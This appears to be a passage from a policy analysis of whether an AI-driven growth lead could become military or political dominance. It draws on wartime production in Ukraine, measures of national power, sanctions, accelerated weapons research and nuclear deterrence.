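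An automated military would remove one reason for quitting, since fewer soldiers would die, but it would not produce a government that Afghans or Vietnamese were willing to obey. The failures in Afghanistan and Vietnam are therefore better evidence about occupying a country than about destroying its army, as the United States did to Iraq's within weeks in 1991.

### Shells and drones in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that rich countries can be slow to turn wealth into ammunition. NATO's members together had more than 20 times Russia's GDP at market exchange rates. Yet in early 2024 NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about three million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. Russia ran its factories around the clock and bought more shells from North Korea. American production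 of the standard 155-millimeter shell rose from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 three years later, well short of the goal of 100,000. Western countries had closed production lines after the Cold War and had few plants left that could make the explosives.

Russia also relied on weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In 2024 the British defense institute RUSI estimated that about 80 percent of the tanks Russian factories were delivering were old ones they had repaired, many of them from Soviet stores.

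Drones were quicker to make. Ukraine reported producing about 300,000 in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million in 2024. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, but Ukraine, with less than a tenth of Russia's GDP, plausibly made more of the war's most important new weapon. Small workshops could assemble drones from motors, batteries and electronics that came largely from China, so China could have cut off both sides' output.

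Russia's advantage in shells did not bring a quick victory. In 2024 Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory and suffered very heavy casualties.

### An eighteen-month war

Whether a growth lead could decide a war depends on how long the war lasts, how soon the leader can convert its factories, and what the rival has in store when it begins. Suppose the follower has already mobilized and makes 100 drones a month throughout an 18-month war, or 1,800 in all. The leader's factories could make 100 a month at the start if it converted them, and their capacity doubles every year. They keep growing during the conversion but make no drones until it ends. The table shows the leader's total output over the war, and what it would be if the leader had started with twice or four times the follower's capacity, which is a one-year or two-year lead:

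| Time to convert | No lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,170 | 6,330 | 12,660 |
| 6 months | 2,450 | 4,900 | 9,790 |
| 12 months | 1,430 | 2,870 | 5,740 |

Fast growth during the war helps less than a lead at its start. A leader that starts level with its rival and needs a year to convert makes fewer drones over the whole war, even though it is making 283 a month by the end. Making weapons also slows growth, because it uses output that could be reinvested. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests only half its output. At that rate, a leader that started level and converted at once would make about 2,500 drones instead of 3,170.

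The follower's initial stock of weapons can matter more than any of this. Suppose the follower starts with 2,000 drones and the leader with none. Even with a two-year lead, a leader that needs a year to convert to military production does not match the follower's total until month 16. Before then, the follower could destroy factories, seize territory or force a settlement, as Germany and Japan tried to do before American production peaked. A follower with nuclear weapons might not let the war last that long.

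If conversion took three months instead of twelve, the same leader would catch up in month eight. Automated factories might convert that quickly, because a general-purpose robot could switch from assembling cars to assembling drones with new software. Ukraine's workshops suggest that fast conversion would work for simple drones. Explosives need special plants, and the West's slow progress with shells suggests that a leader would have to build those plants before the war began.

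## How does national wealth become power over other countries?

A dominant country would usually get its way without fighting. Power in this sense means getting other governments to do what they would not otherwise do, and wealth is only one source of it. Sytsma writes that whether a decisive economic advantage leads to political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice, which his model leaves out.

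### What to count

GDP overstates the strength of poor, populous countries because it includes the food, clothing and shelter that keep people alive, which a government cannot turn into weapons or foreign loans.

Political scientists have most often used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) instead. It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. The index gives China 17 percent of the world's capabilities in 1860, the year British and French troops occupied Beijing. It ranks the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1980s. Because the index includes steel and soldiers but not software, a country that used AI mainly in offices and laboratories could become much richer without its score rising much.

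Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that measures like these mislead because they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of his 2018 book, the liabilities he would subtract for China include propping up unprofitable companies and feeding, policing and cleaning up after a fifth of humanity.

Nobody has records of such costs for most countries over the past two centuries, so Beckley uses a shortcut:

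net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person = GDP² / population

If two countries have the same GDP, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. Income per person was also the best predictor of victory in the battles that Beckley (2010) studied.

The table compares Britain with Qing China, using Maddison's estimates of GDP:

| Britain as a multiple of China | 1820 | 1850 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
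| GDP | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| GDP per person | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 0.45 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |

China's economy was larger than Britain's throughout this period. On Beckley's measure, Britain drew level around 1850 and was three times as strong by 1870, which fits China's later defeats much better than the size of the two economies does. But the First Opium War ended in 1842, when China was still ahead on that measure. Maddison's figures for China's income per person are largely assumptions, so Britain could have drawn level a decade or more earlier or later.

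Another measure, "surplus domestic product", is GDP minus what a country needs to keep its population alive. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed it in 2020, and *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, describes it. If subsistence cost $400 per person a year in Maddison's dollars, China had a surplus of about $82 billion in 1850 and Britain had about $52 billion. This measure also puts China ahead eight years after it lost the war, so the size of its surplus cannot explain the defeat.

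### How well does the net measure predict?

Beckley tested his measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. He reports that it predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross measures such as GDP. He also replaced the measures used in recent studies from leading journals with his own, and in most of them the statistical model fitted the data better.

CINC is a weak benchmark, however. In 2019 the political scientists Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the usual comparison of two countries' CINC scores predicted how disputes would end barely better than guessing. They used machine learning to build a much better predictor from the same data, which suggests that part of the problem is how CINC combines its components.

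The test also depends on a few countries. GDP and Beckley's measure usually predict the same winner. They differ when a poor, populous country faces a smaller, richer one, and among the great powers the poor, populous country is mostly China or Russia. Both lost repeatedly for reasons that included bad government, so the test cannot easily separate the effect of low income from that of bad government.

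The measure is also very sensitive to how economists convert currencies. At market exchange rates, the United States had about 1.6 times China's GDP in 2024, and Beckley's formula makes it ten times as strong. Adjusted for China's lower prices, China's GDP was larger, and the formula makes the United States only about 2.4 times as strong. GDP at market rates is better for comparing what each country can buy abroad, and price-adjusted GDP is better for comparing how many soldiers or locally made drones it can afford.

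Emma Ashford, one of the H-Diplo reviewers, praises Beckley for counting costs but considers every numerical measure of power imperfect. She notes that the share of GDP a country spends on defense is a poor guide to what its forces can do.

The choice of measure matters a great deal when one country outgrows the others. If two countries start with equal populations and output, and one grows at 30 percent a year and the other at 3, the gap in GDP after ten years is tenfold, but on Beckley's formula it is more than a hundredfold. The tenfold figure is probably closer to the truth. Multiplying by income per person is a substitute for subtracting living costs, and those costs take only a small part of GDP once both countries are well above subsistence.

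### From a rich country to a strong state

A government can use only the wealth that it can tax, borrow or direct. In the 1840s the Qing government officially collected about 40 million taels of silver a year, worth roughly £13 million. Local officials collected more for their own use. The British government collected about £50 million from an economy a quarter the size of China's, and it could also borrow cheaply. This helps explain why China lost the First Opium War despite its larger surplus.

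The political scientist and journalist Fareed Zakaria built a theory on this difference in *From Wealth to Power* (1998). He distinguishes national power, the resources of the whole country, from state power, the portion the central government can extract and use as it decides. His main case is the United States after the Civil War ended in 1865.

By the 1870s the American economy was larger than Britain's, but the United States had little influence abroad. Secretary of State William Seward agreed in 1867 to buy the Danish West Indies, but the Senate never approved the treaty. In 1870 it rejected President Grant's treaty to annex what is now the Dominican Republic. In the 1880s the American navy was smaller than Italy's, although American industry was many times larger. Zakaria attributes this to a small federal government, in debt from the Civil War, and a Congress that blocked presidents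 who wanted to expand. Policy changed as the civil service became more professional and the presidency stronger. In 1898 the United States annexed Hawaii and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain.

Zakaria's case is more persuasive about overseas expansion than about American ambition in general. The army was conquering the last independent Native American peoples in the same decades, so the government could use force when the target was nearby and settlers wanted the land. The United States also had no strong neighbor to fear, which made a large navy seem unnecessary.

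A delay of about 25 years would matter a great deal in an economy that doubled every year. The delay should be shorter today, because the governments of rich countries already collect a quarter or more of national income and have permanent armed forces. But they spend most of that money on pensions, health care and other services that voters would defend.

Japan in the 1980s had an effective government and the second-largest economy in the capitalist world, but it kept military spending close to 1 percent of GDP and relied on the United States for protection. That reliance gave Washington a great deal of influence in economic disputes. Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States in 1981, to let the yen rise in 1985 and to give foreign chipmakers better access to its market in 1986. It paid about $13 billion toward the 1991 Gulf War but sent no troops to fight and had little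 influence over how the war was run. Japan could have afforded a much larger military, but its constitution, public opinion and its neighbors' memories of the Second World War discouraged it from building one, and the American alliance made it seem unnecessary.

Binder expects automation to remove some of these obstacles, because a country with fully automated arms factories would also need fewer and fewer soldiers. A small state with an automated industrial base could then have far more firepower than a more populous state without one. Small rich countries were often vulnerable in the past. Kuwait had a much higher income per person than Iraq in 1990, and the Iraqi army overran it within two days. Drone factories could have given Kuwait a better chance, but only if its government had ordered the drones before the invasion.

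Defenders would have automated factories too, or could buy drones from countries that had them. According to H-Diplo, Beckley thought in 2018 that China's neighbors could keep it from controlling most of its nearby seas and airspace, even without American help. China's economy was much larger than any of theirs, but it takes less force to sink an invasion fleet than to protect one. A growth leader would therefore need a much larger advantage to conquer a prepared neighbor than to defend itself.

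### When economic pressure works

Trade gives one country power over another when the other would lose more by ending it. Suppose two countries trade $10 billion of goods a year. That is 20 percent of output for a country with a $50 billion economy, but only 0.1 percent for one with a $10 trillion economy. The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) and emphasized that a country gains influence by making itself hard to replace as a trading partner. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany paid high prices for Bulgarian tobacco and other farm goods, and by 1939 it was buying about two thirds of Bulgaria's exports. A quarrel with Berlin would have forced Bulgaria to find new customers for those goods.

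*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), a widely cited study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, examined 204 cases, most of them from the twentieth century, and judged 34 percent at least partly successful. Sanctions worked in about half of the cases where the goal was a modest change of policy, about 31 percent where it was to change a government, and about 21 percent where it was to stop a military campaign. They also worked better on friends than on enemies, because friends trade more with the country that threatens them and worry less that giving in will lead to further demands.

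Even these rates may be too high. The political scientist Robert Pape reexamined 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, the target gave way to military force or never made the concession. But both counts probably miss many cases in which the threat of sanctions succeeded and nobody had to impose them.

Economic pressure worked on a powerful ally in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Britain and France attacked Egypt, the United States refused to support the pound and blocked British access to emergency loans from the IMF. Britain soon agreed to withdraw, even though it had nuclear weapons. It needed dollars within weeks, no one else could supply enough of them, and leaving Egypt did not threaten its survival. Economic pressure did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine in 2022. Western governments froze about $300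 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from international payments, but Russia still had oil to sell and found buyers in China and India. Its GDP fell by only 1 or 2 percent that year.

A smaller economy can also coerce a larger one if it controls something essential. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, and some American and European carmakers had to stop production lines. Within months, the United States lifted its restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a trade truce. But using this control can weaken it. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut China's share of Japan's supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade.

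AI could become a supply of this kind. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that the leading AI companies could harm a country by denying it access to essential applications, as if its workers had gone on a national strike. Suppose imported AI does 40 percent of a country's work, and the country's production equation gives labor an exponent of two thirds and capital one third. Losing the AI would leave the country with 60 percent of its labor and cut output by about 29 percent, far more than Russia's output fell in 2022.

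The damage would be much smaller if the country could switch to a weaker model. If that model did three quarters of the same work, output would fall by only about 7 percent. Carvalho's scenario also depends on rivals finding it hard and expensive to catch up with the best models. Freely downloadable models would reduce the leader's power even if they were a year behind, as long as the country had enough chips to run them. A government that rented both the AI and the computing power from abroad would be much more exposed.

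A leader with this power would probably do better by asking for small concessions than by demanding submission. To keep their access to AI, other governments might accept its technical standards or stop buying from its rivals. They would resist much harder if they expected to lose their independence. Each time the leader cut off a country's access, other customers would also see why they needed their own supply.

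### Who would control the wealth?

In Sytsma's model, 70 percent of income goes to labor and 30 percent to capital. If AI replaces workers, labor's share stays at 70 percent but pays for AI labor instead of human wages. He notes that who receives this income depends on who owns or deploys the AI.

This would also change what a government could tax. More than four fifths of American federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If a government takes 25 percent of wages and 10 percent of capital income, it collects 20.5 percent of GDP under Sytsma's shares. If AI then did all the work and its earnings were taxed as capital income, the government would collect only 10 percent. Output would have to roughly double for the government to collect as much as before. In Zakaria's terms, national power would then have grown without any increase in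 state power. The government could raise its rates, but a few very large companies would pay most of the tax, and they would have the money to oppose the increase and a strong reason to do so.

Binder worries about the opposite case, in which the state becomes too independent of its people. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that this has helped make them accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and Binder argues that automation could let every government do the same.

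The evidence on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that it tends to keep authoritarian governments in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found little sign that oil made them less democratic. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, remained one. A country's institutions when the wealth arrives seem to matter a great deal. But oil states still need some workers and police, so their history may understate the political effect of an economy that needs neither.

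Carvalho has a similar worry about AI companies. In an extreme scenario that he considers unlikely but increasingly possible, governments competing with foreign rivals exempt these companies from ordinary rules, and the companies buy up energy, logistics and other industries. They also become partners of the security services because their work matters to national security. A small group then controls the AI and much of the economy and no longer needs the rest of the population, so it has little reason to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho asks who would control this group.

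His scenario also conflicts with the growth view, because he thinks GDP could shrink dramatically if machines replaced people. Binder's calculation suggests that GDP need not shrink, since factories can keep growing by supplying one another and governments can buy weapons even if consumers have no wages. But a small elite might prefer security at home to rapid growth or influence abroad.

So far, governments have been able to overrule AI companies. In 2026, according to Binder, the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities. A government can also tax a company, regulate it or take it over, unless it depends on that company for its defense.

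The British East India Company is a partial precedent for a company becoming too useful to control easily. It governed much of India and had its own army, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, after the company asked for a government loan, and took over Indian policy in stages. The Crown replaced the company as India's ruler only in 1858, after a major rebellion.

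The risk to other countries would depend on who was in charge. Companies competing for profit would tend to keep selling AI abroad, as Davidson expects. A democratic government could threaten to cut off access, but it would have to answer to exporters who lost money and voters who paid higher prices. A small group that controlled both the government and the AI industry could ignore these objections, so it could most easily use its wealth to coerce other countries.

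## Could faster science produce a decisive military surprise?

AI that can do an engineer's work could also do research, so a country with enough of it might invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. It might then dominate those rivals without outproducing them or threatening their trade.

### A century of research in a decade

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. He expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI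 much smarter than the best human scientists, could be decisive. If progress were fast enough, he thinks a few months' lead might be decisive too.

Like Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution, this one multiplies the lead by the speed of progress. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. A four-month lead, like OpenAI's over DeepSeek, equals only a little over three years, and rival great powers have often coexisted despite gaps of that size.

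MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Ten times the effort would be too little because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If the pace of discovery rose with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, a tenfold pace would take 100 times as many researchers. New ideas also keep getting harder to find, so the number of researchers needed keeps rising.

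MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply many times the research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade. In 2025 they estimated that AI's research capacity was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with 4 percent for human researchers. Even if it grew only fivefold a year after AI had matched human researchers, it would increase about ten million-fold in a decade. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for delays from physical experiments, drug trials and equipment shortages, and still consider that much progress more likely than not.

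That allowance for experiments is a guess, and thinking cannot always replace a missing measurement. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They add that average progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics stood still. But a military surprise depends on progress in the fields that a weapon needs, and a country could make a century's progress in mathematics and computer science without getting a better jet engine.

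### The Gulf War as a technology gap

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to what he considers a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

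In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argued that technology alone cannot explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War. Two US Marine divisions used mainly 1960s tanks, without the Army's thermal sights or modern armor, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they also faced Iraqi units that fought back. In the Army's own exercises in California, units with the newest tanks almost always lost to an opposing force that simulated Soviet-designed tanks like Iraq's, because that force made few mistakes.

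The Iraqis made many mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles showed attackers where the tanks were from thousands of meters away and did not stop shells. Iraqi outposts also failed to give warning. At the Battle of 73 Easting, some crews apparently mistook the first explosions for an air raid and left their tanks to take shelter. In about 40 minutes there, an American unit of nine tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armored vehicles.

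Biddle concluded that advanced weapons had made mistakes far more damaging. A gun that can destroy an exposed tank at 3,000 meters cannot hit one that its crew has dug in properly. The attackers also needed skill to exploit the defenders' mistakes, so neither better weapons nor better soldiers alone would have produced such low losses.

If Biddle is right, a 30-year lead would be devastating against a badly trained army and much less so against a competent one. Perry World House likewise expects AGI to increase the leader's advantage over unprepared militaries more than over advanced ones. But this evidence may not apply to a much larger lead. At Omdurman, better trenches would have helped the Sudanese army, but probably not enough to beat machine guns. AI might also help the leader make fewer mistakes and find more of the enemy's.

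Even the coalition's victory had limited political results, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that the United States had not achieved its objectives in its war with Iran, despite being far more powerful by every measure. Iranian attacks had destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft.

### From a discovery to a weapon in use

A discovery changes a war only after engineers have turned it into equipment, factories have made enough of it and soldiers have learned to use it. An armed force also needs a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with the new equipment. AI would speed up some of this work much more than the rest:

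| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Theory, simulation, software, choosing experiments | Physical experiments, scarce materials |
| Testing | Analyzing results, simulated trials | Building prototypes, firing or flying them, fixing failures |
| Production | Planning factories and, later, robot labor | New plants, tools, special materials |
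| Training and doctrine | Simulated exercises, software that operates the weapon | Reorganizing units, changing careers and war plans |

The most expensive American weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. Suppose those 12 years consist of four for research and design, three for testing, three for production and two for training. If AI made research and design ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the program would still take 8.4 years. If testing and production also took a third as long, it would take 4.4 years.

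Better research might shorten testing too. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs on a Pentagon fast track intended to last five years had begun with immature technologies. An Army program to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets had produced no operational capability after three attempts over eight years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). AI might have found the technical problems earlier. But skipping tests would be risky, especially for AI-controlled weapons. Perry World House warns that an early military AGI could have blind spots for an enemy to exploit.

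Twelve years is also a peacetime figure. Ukraine put new drones into use within months, and the United States built the atomic bomb three years after it began the project in earnest. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably remove many of the delays that GAO describes, but it would still need time to build chemical plants.

Slow production would delay a follower too, so it wouldn't by itself shorten the leader's head start. But it would limit how many weapons the leader could make in that time. Suppose a new factory's output rises steadily and takes two years to reach full speed. A leader with a two-year lead would make the equivalent of one year's full-speed output before its rival's factory opened. With a six-month lead it would make only a sixteenth as much, because it would have a quarter of the time and its average rate would be a quarter as high.

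Automated factories could reduce this problem, but they would probably arrive after research speeds up, so for a while the leader might invent weapons faster than it could build them. Cyberweapons are an exception because copying software takes almost no time. However, an attack can show the victim which flaw to fix.

### Four earlier surprises

The twentieth century's best-known military inventions took between two and a half and 14 years to go from a breakthrough, or the start of a project, to important use in war:

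| Invention | Start | First important use | First effective answer by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-wave aircraft radar | 1940 | 1943 | 1943, German warning receivers |
| Proximity fuse | 1940 | 1943 | None during the war |
| Atomic bomb | 1938, discovery of fission | 1945 | 1949, Soviet bomb |
| Stealth aircraft | 1977, first test flight | 1991 | 1999, an aircraft shot down over Serbia |

Britain and Germany both had radar when the Second World War began. In 1940 Britain used it better, because control room staff received sightings by telephone and used them to direct fighter pilots. Britain then gained a technical lead with the cavity magnetron, a device that made small, precise radar sets possible. In the spring of 1943, aircraft with these sets found German submarines whose crews could not detect the new signals. Germany lost about 40 submarines in May and withdrew the rest from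 the main convoy routes. Longer-range aircraft, more escort ships and codebreaking also contributed to this defeat. By then Germany had recovered a magnetron from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam, and within months it had receivers that could pick up the signals.

A proximity fuse is a tiny radio set that explodes a shell when it comes near its target. It helped American ships shoot down Japanese aircraft and helped gunners in England destroy flying bombs. The Axis never fielded one, partly because American commanders long refused to let gunners fire these shells over enemy territory, where the enemy might recover a dud. This restriction helped protect the secret but made the weapon less useful.

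The atomic bomb was the most powerful of the four surprises, and its history shows how slow production can be. About four fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to plants for making uranium and plutonium. Soviet spies could steal designs but not uranium or reactors, so slow production protected the American lead once the United States had finished its own plants. Even so, the United States didn't gain control over its rival during its four-year monopoly. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

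The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted much longer. Lockheed's engineers drew on equations that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in 1962. The hard part was designing and building the aircraft. No other country put a stealth fighter into service until China did in 2017, 34 years after the first American squadron became operational. In 1999 Serbian forces shot down an American stealth aircraft with a Soviet-designed missile system from the 1960s. Stealth made it easier for the United States to fight Iraq and Serbia, but it didn't let Washington dictate to Russia or China.

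### Why armies adopt new weapons at different speeds

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force has to change its recruitment, training and operations. Stealth is expensive, complicated and useless to civilians, which helps explain why few countries copied it. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but they require fewer organizational changes and become easier to acquire as knowledge spreads.

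Horowitz applies this theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia's army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate troops quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, then used it mainly to find targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that carriers could attack on their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

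An inventor may be slow to use its own invention. Horowitz notes that the US Air Force, led by fighter pilots, was hesitant to invest in drones, and that the Pentagon declined to fund a drone that could land on a carrier by itself. A new weapon can also make the leader's old ones obsolete. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, did this to every older battleship, including Britain's own. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, this helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

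Rivals can also counter a new weapon more cheaply than by copying it. Most countries responded to American aircraft carriers by buying submarines and anti-ship missiles. In Ukraine, both sides use jammers and simple netting against drones. A leader in science would have to invent weapons that its rivals could not counter cheaply, and keep doing so as those rivals adapted.

Commercial uses make a technology spread faster, which suggests military AI would be easier to copy than stealth technology. Horowitz adds that expensive computing hardware could slow AI's spread. His theory may fit an automated army less well than a human one, since drones need no retraining. But senior officers would still have to approve any change in tactics, and more officers would have reason to object as the change removed more human jobs.

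### What AI has done in science

AI's scientific results are easiest to trust in mathematics, where other people or programs can check every step. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The competition's graders marked Google's answers, and OpenAI had former medalists mark its answers. That October, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, replied that the model had only found solutions already in print. By January 2026, AI systems had produced new proofs for a few Erdős problems, and the proof-checking program Lean had verified them.

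AI's best-tested success in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2020 independent judges compared its predictions with unpublished experimental results and found many of the predictions about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind has since used it to predict more than 200 million structures. Drugs take longer because they need human trials. Insilico Medicine said AI helped it go from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease in 18 months. Testing the drug in people took several more years, and the first trial to look for a benefit had only 71 patients, too few to show whether it works.

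Claims about materials have held up less well. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists in California, examined some of them and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The same year, a team with a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reexamined the data and concluded that the team had made no new compounds. Because it had no confidence in the data, MIT in 2025 disowned a much-discussed paper in which a doctoral student reported that AI had raised a company's discoveries of new materials by 44 percent.

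80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a study in which scientists using AI produced about 30 percent more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who did not, with no loss of quality. Papers are a weak measure of discovery because AI also makes them quicker to write. Even a 30 percent rise in discoveries would be far short of the tenfold increase that Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

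Most of these results concern research and design. They suggest that AI could help a weapons laboratory calculate, search through candidate designs and write software. They provide little evidence on whether AI could shorten testing, production or training. Of AI's abilities, hacking comes closest to direct military use, as the American export controls on Claude Fable 5 suggest.

### The Genesis Mission and China's programs

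President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. His order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform, and to review how its laboratories could use robots for experiments. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. It runs 17 national laboratories, including the three that design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and it counts national security among the mission's main goals.

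The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. If productivity rose steadily to that level, ten years of research would yield about 14 years of progress at the old pace. That would be a large gain for a government program, but far short of a century of progress in a decade. The robotic laboratories may matter more for weapons than the AI models do, because they could speed up experiments that thinking alone cannot replace.

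China has pursued the same aim through several programs. Its science ministry and main research funder started an AI for science program in 2023, and science comes first among the areas in the AI Plus plan. China's large robotics industry could also help it automate laboratories. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the armed forces try to use the work of civilian companies and universities. Officers would then have to reorganize their units around the results, as the navy has been doing with aircraft carriers for more than two decades.

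## Does nuclear deterrence limit what a growth lead can buy?

A country that cannot match the leader's industrial output may still be able to destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with devastating retaliation. A country has this capability if enough of its weapons would survive the worst attack its enemy could make and then reach their targets.

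Deterrence requires only a few warheads to get through, so even a poor country can afford it. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads. If an American attack destroyed 90 percent of them and missile defenses stopped half of the rest, three would still explode, perhaps over Seoul, Tokyo or Los Angeles. Few of the things Washington wants from North Korea are worth that loss.

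In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that deterrence is a key check on what an AI leader could do to its strongest rivals, and that it will probably hold. They draw on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who thought that the side willing to run the greater risk wins disputes between nuclear powers, regardless of which side is richer. A weak state will usually risk more to keep its territory or its government than a strong state will to take them. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output. These leads have not forced Russia or North Korea to give way on what they care about most.

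### The three largest arsenals

| Early 2026 | Warheads available for use | Already on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | about 620 | about 34 |

The American total comes from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), and the Russian total from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* gives the numbers already deployed. No treaty has limited any of the three arsenals since New START, the last such agreement between Washington and Moscow, expired in February 2026.

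China's nuclear deterrent is weaker than its warhead total suggests. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so it would have few weapons ready to fire if it were attacked by surprise. Warheads in deep storage might survive for later use. China is also filling three new missile silo fields and giving its submarines longer-range missiles.

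The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would mean adding about 95 a year. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that since the 1960s the size of China's force has depended on which country its leaders saw as their main adversary. If he is right, a growing American lead would itself give China a reason to build more.

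### Finding every weapon

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. A state could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. The first, which strategists call a splendid first strike, is hardest to carry out against submarines and mobile launchers.

Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the sensors found.

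A large economy could build a great many drones to find submarines, but quieter submarines would quickly offset that advantage. Suppose submarines patrol 10 million square miles and a drone can detect one five miles away. Covering the area takes at least 127,000 drones. If quieter submarines cut the detection range to one mile, it takes about 3.2 million. The number of drones needed is inversely proportional to the square of the detection range, so an economy ten times as large could offset only about a threefold cut in range.

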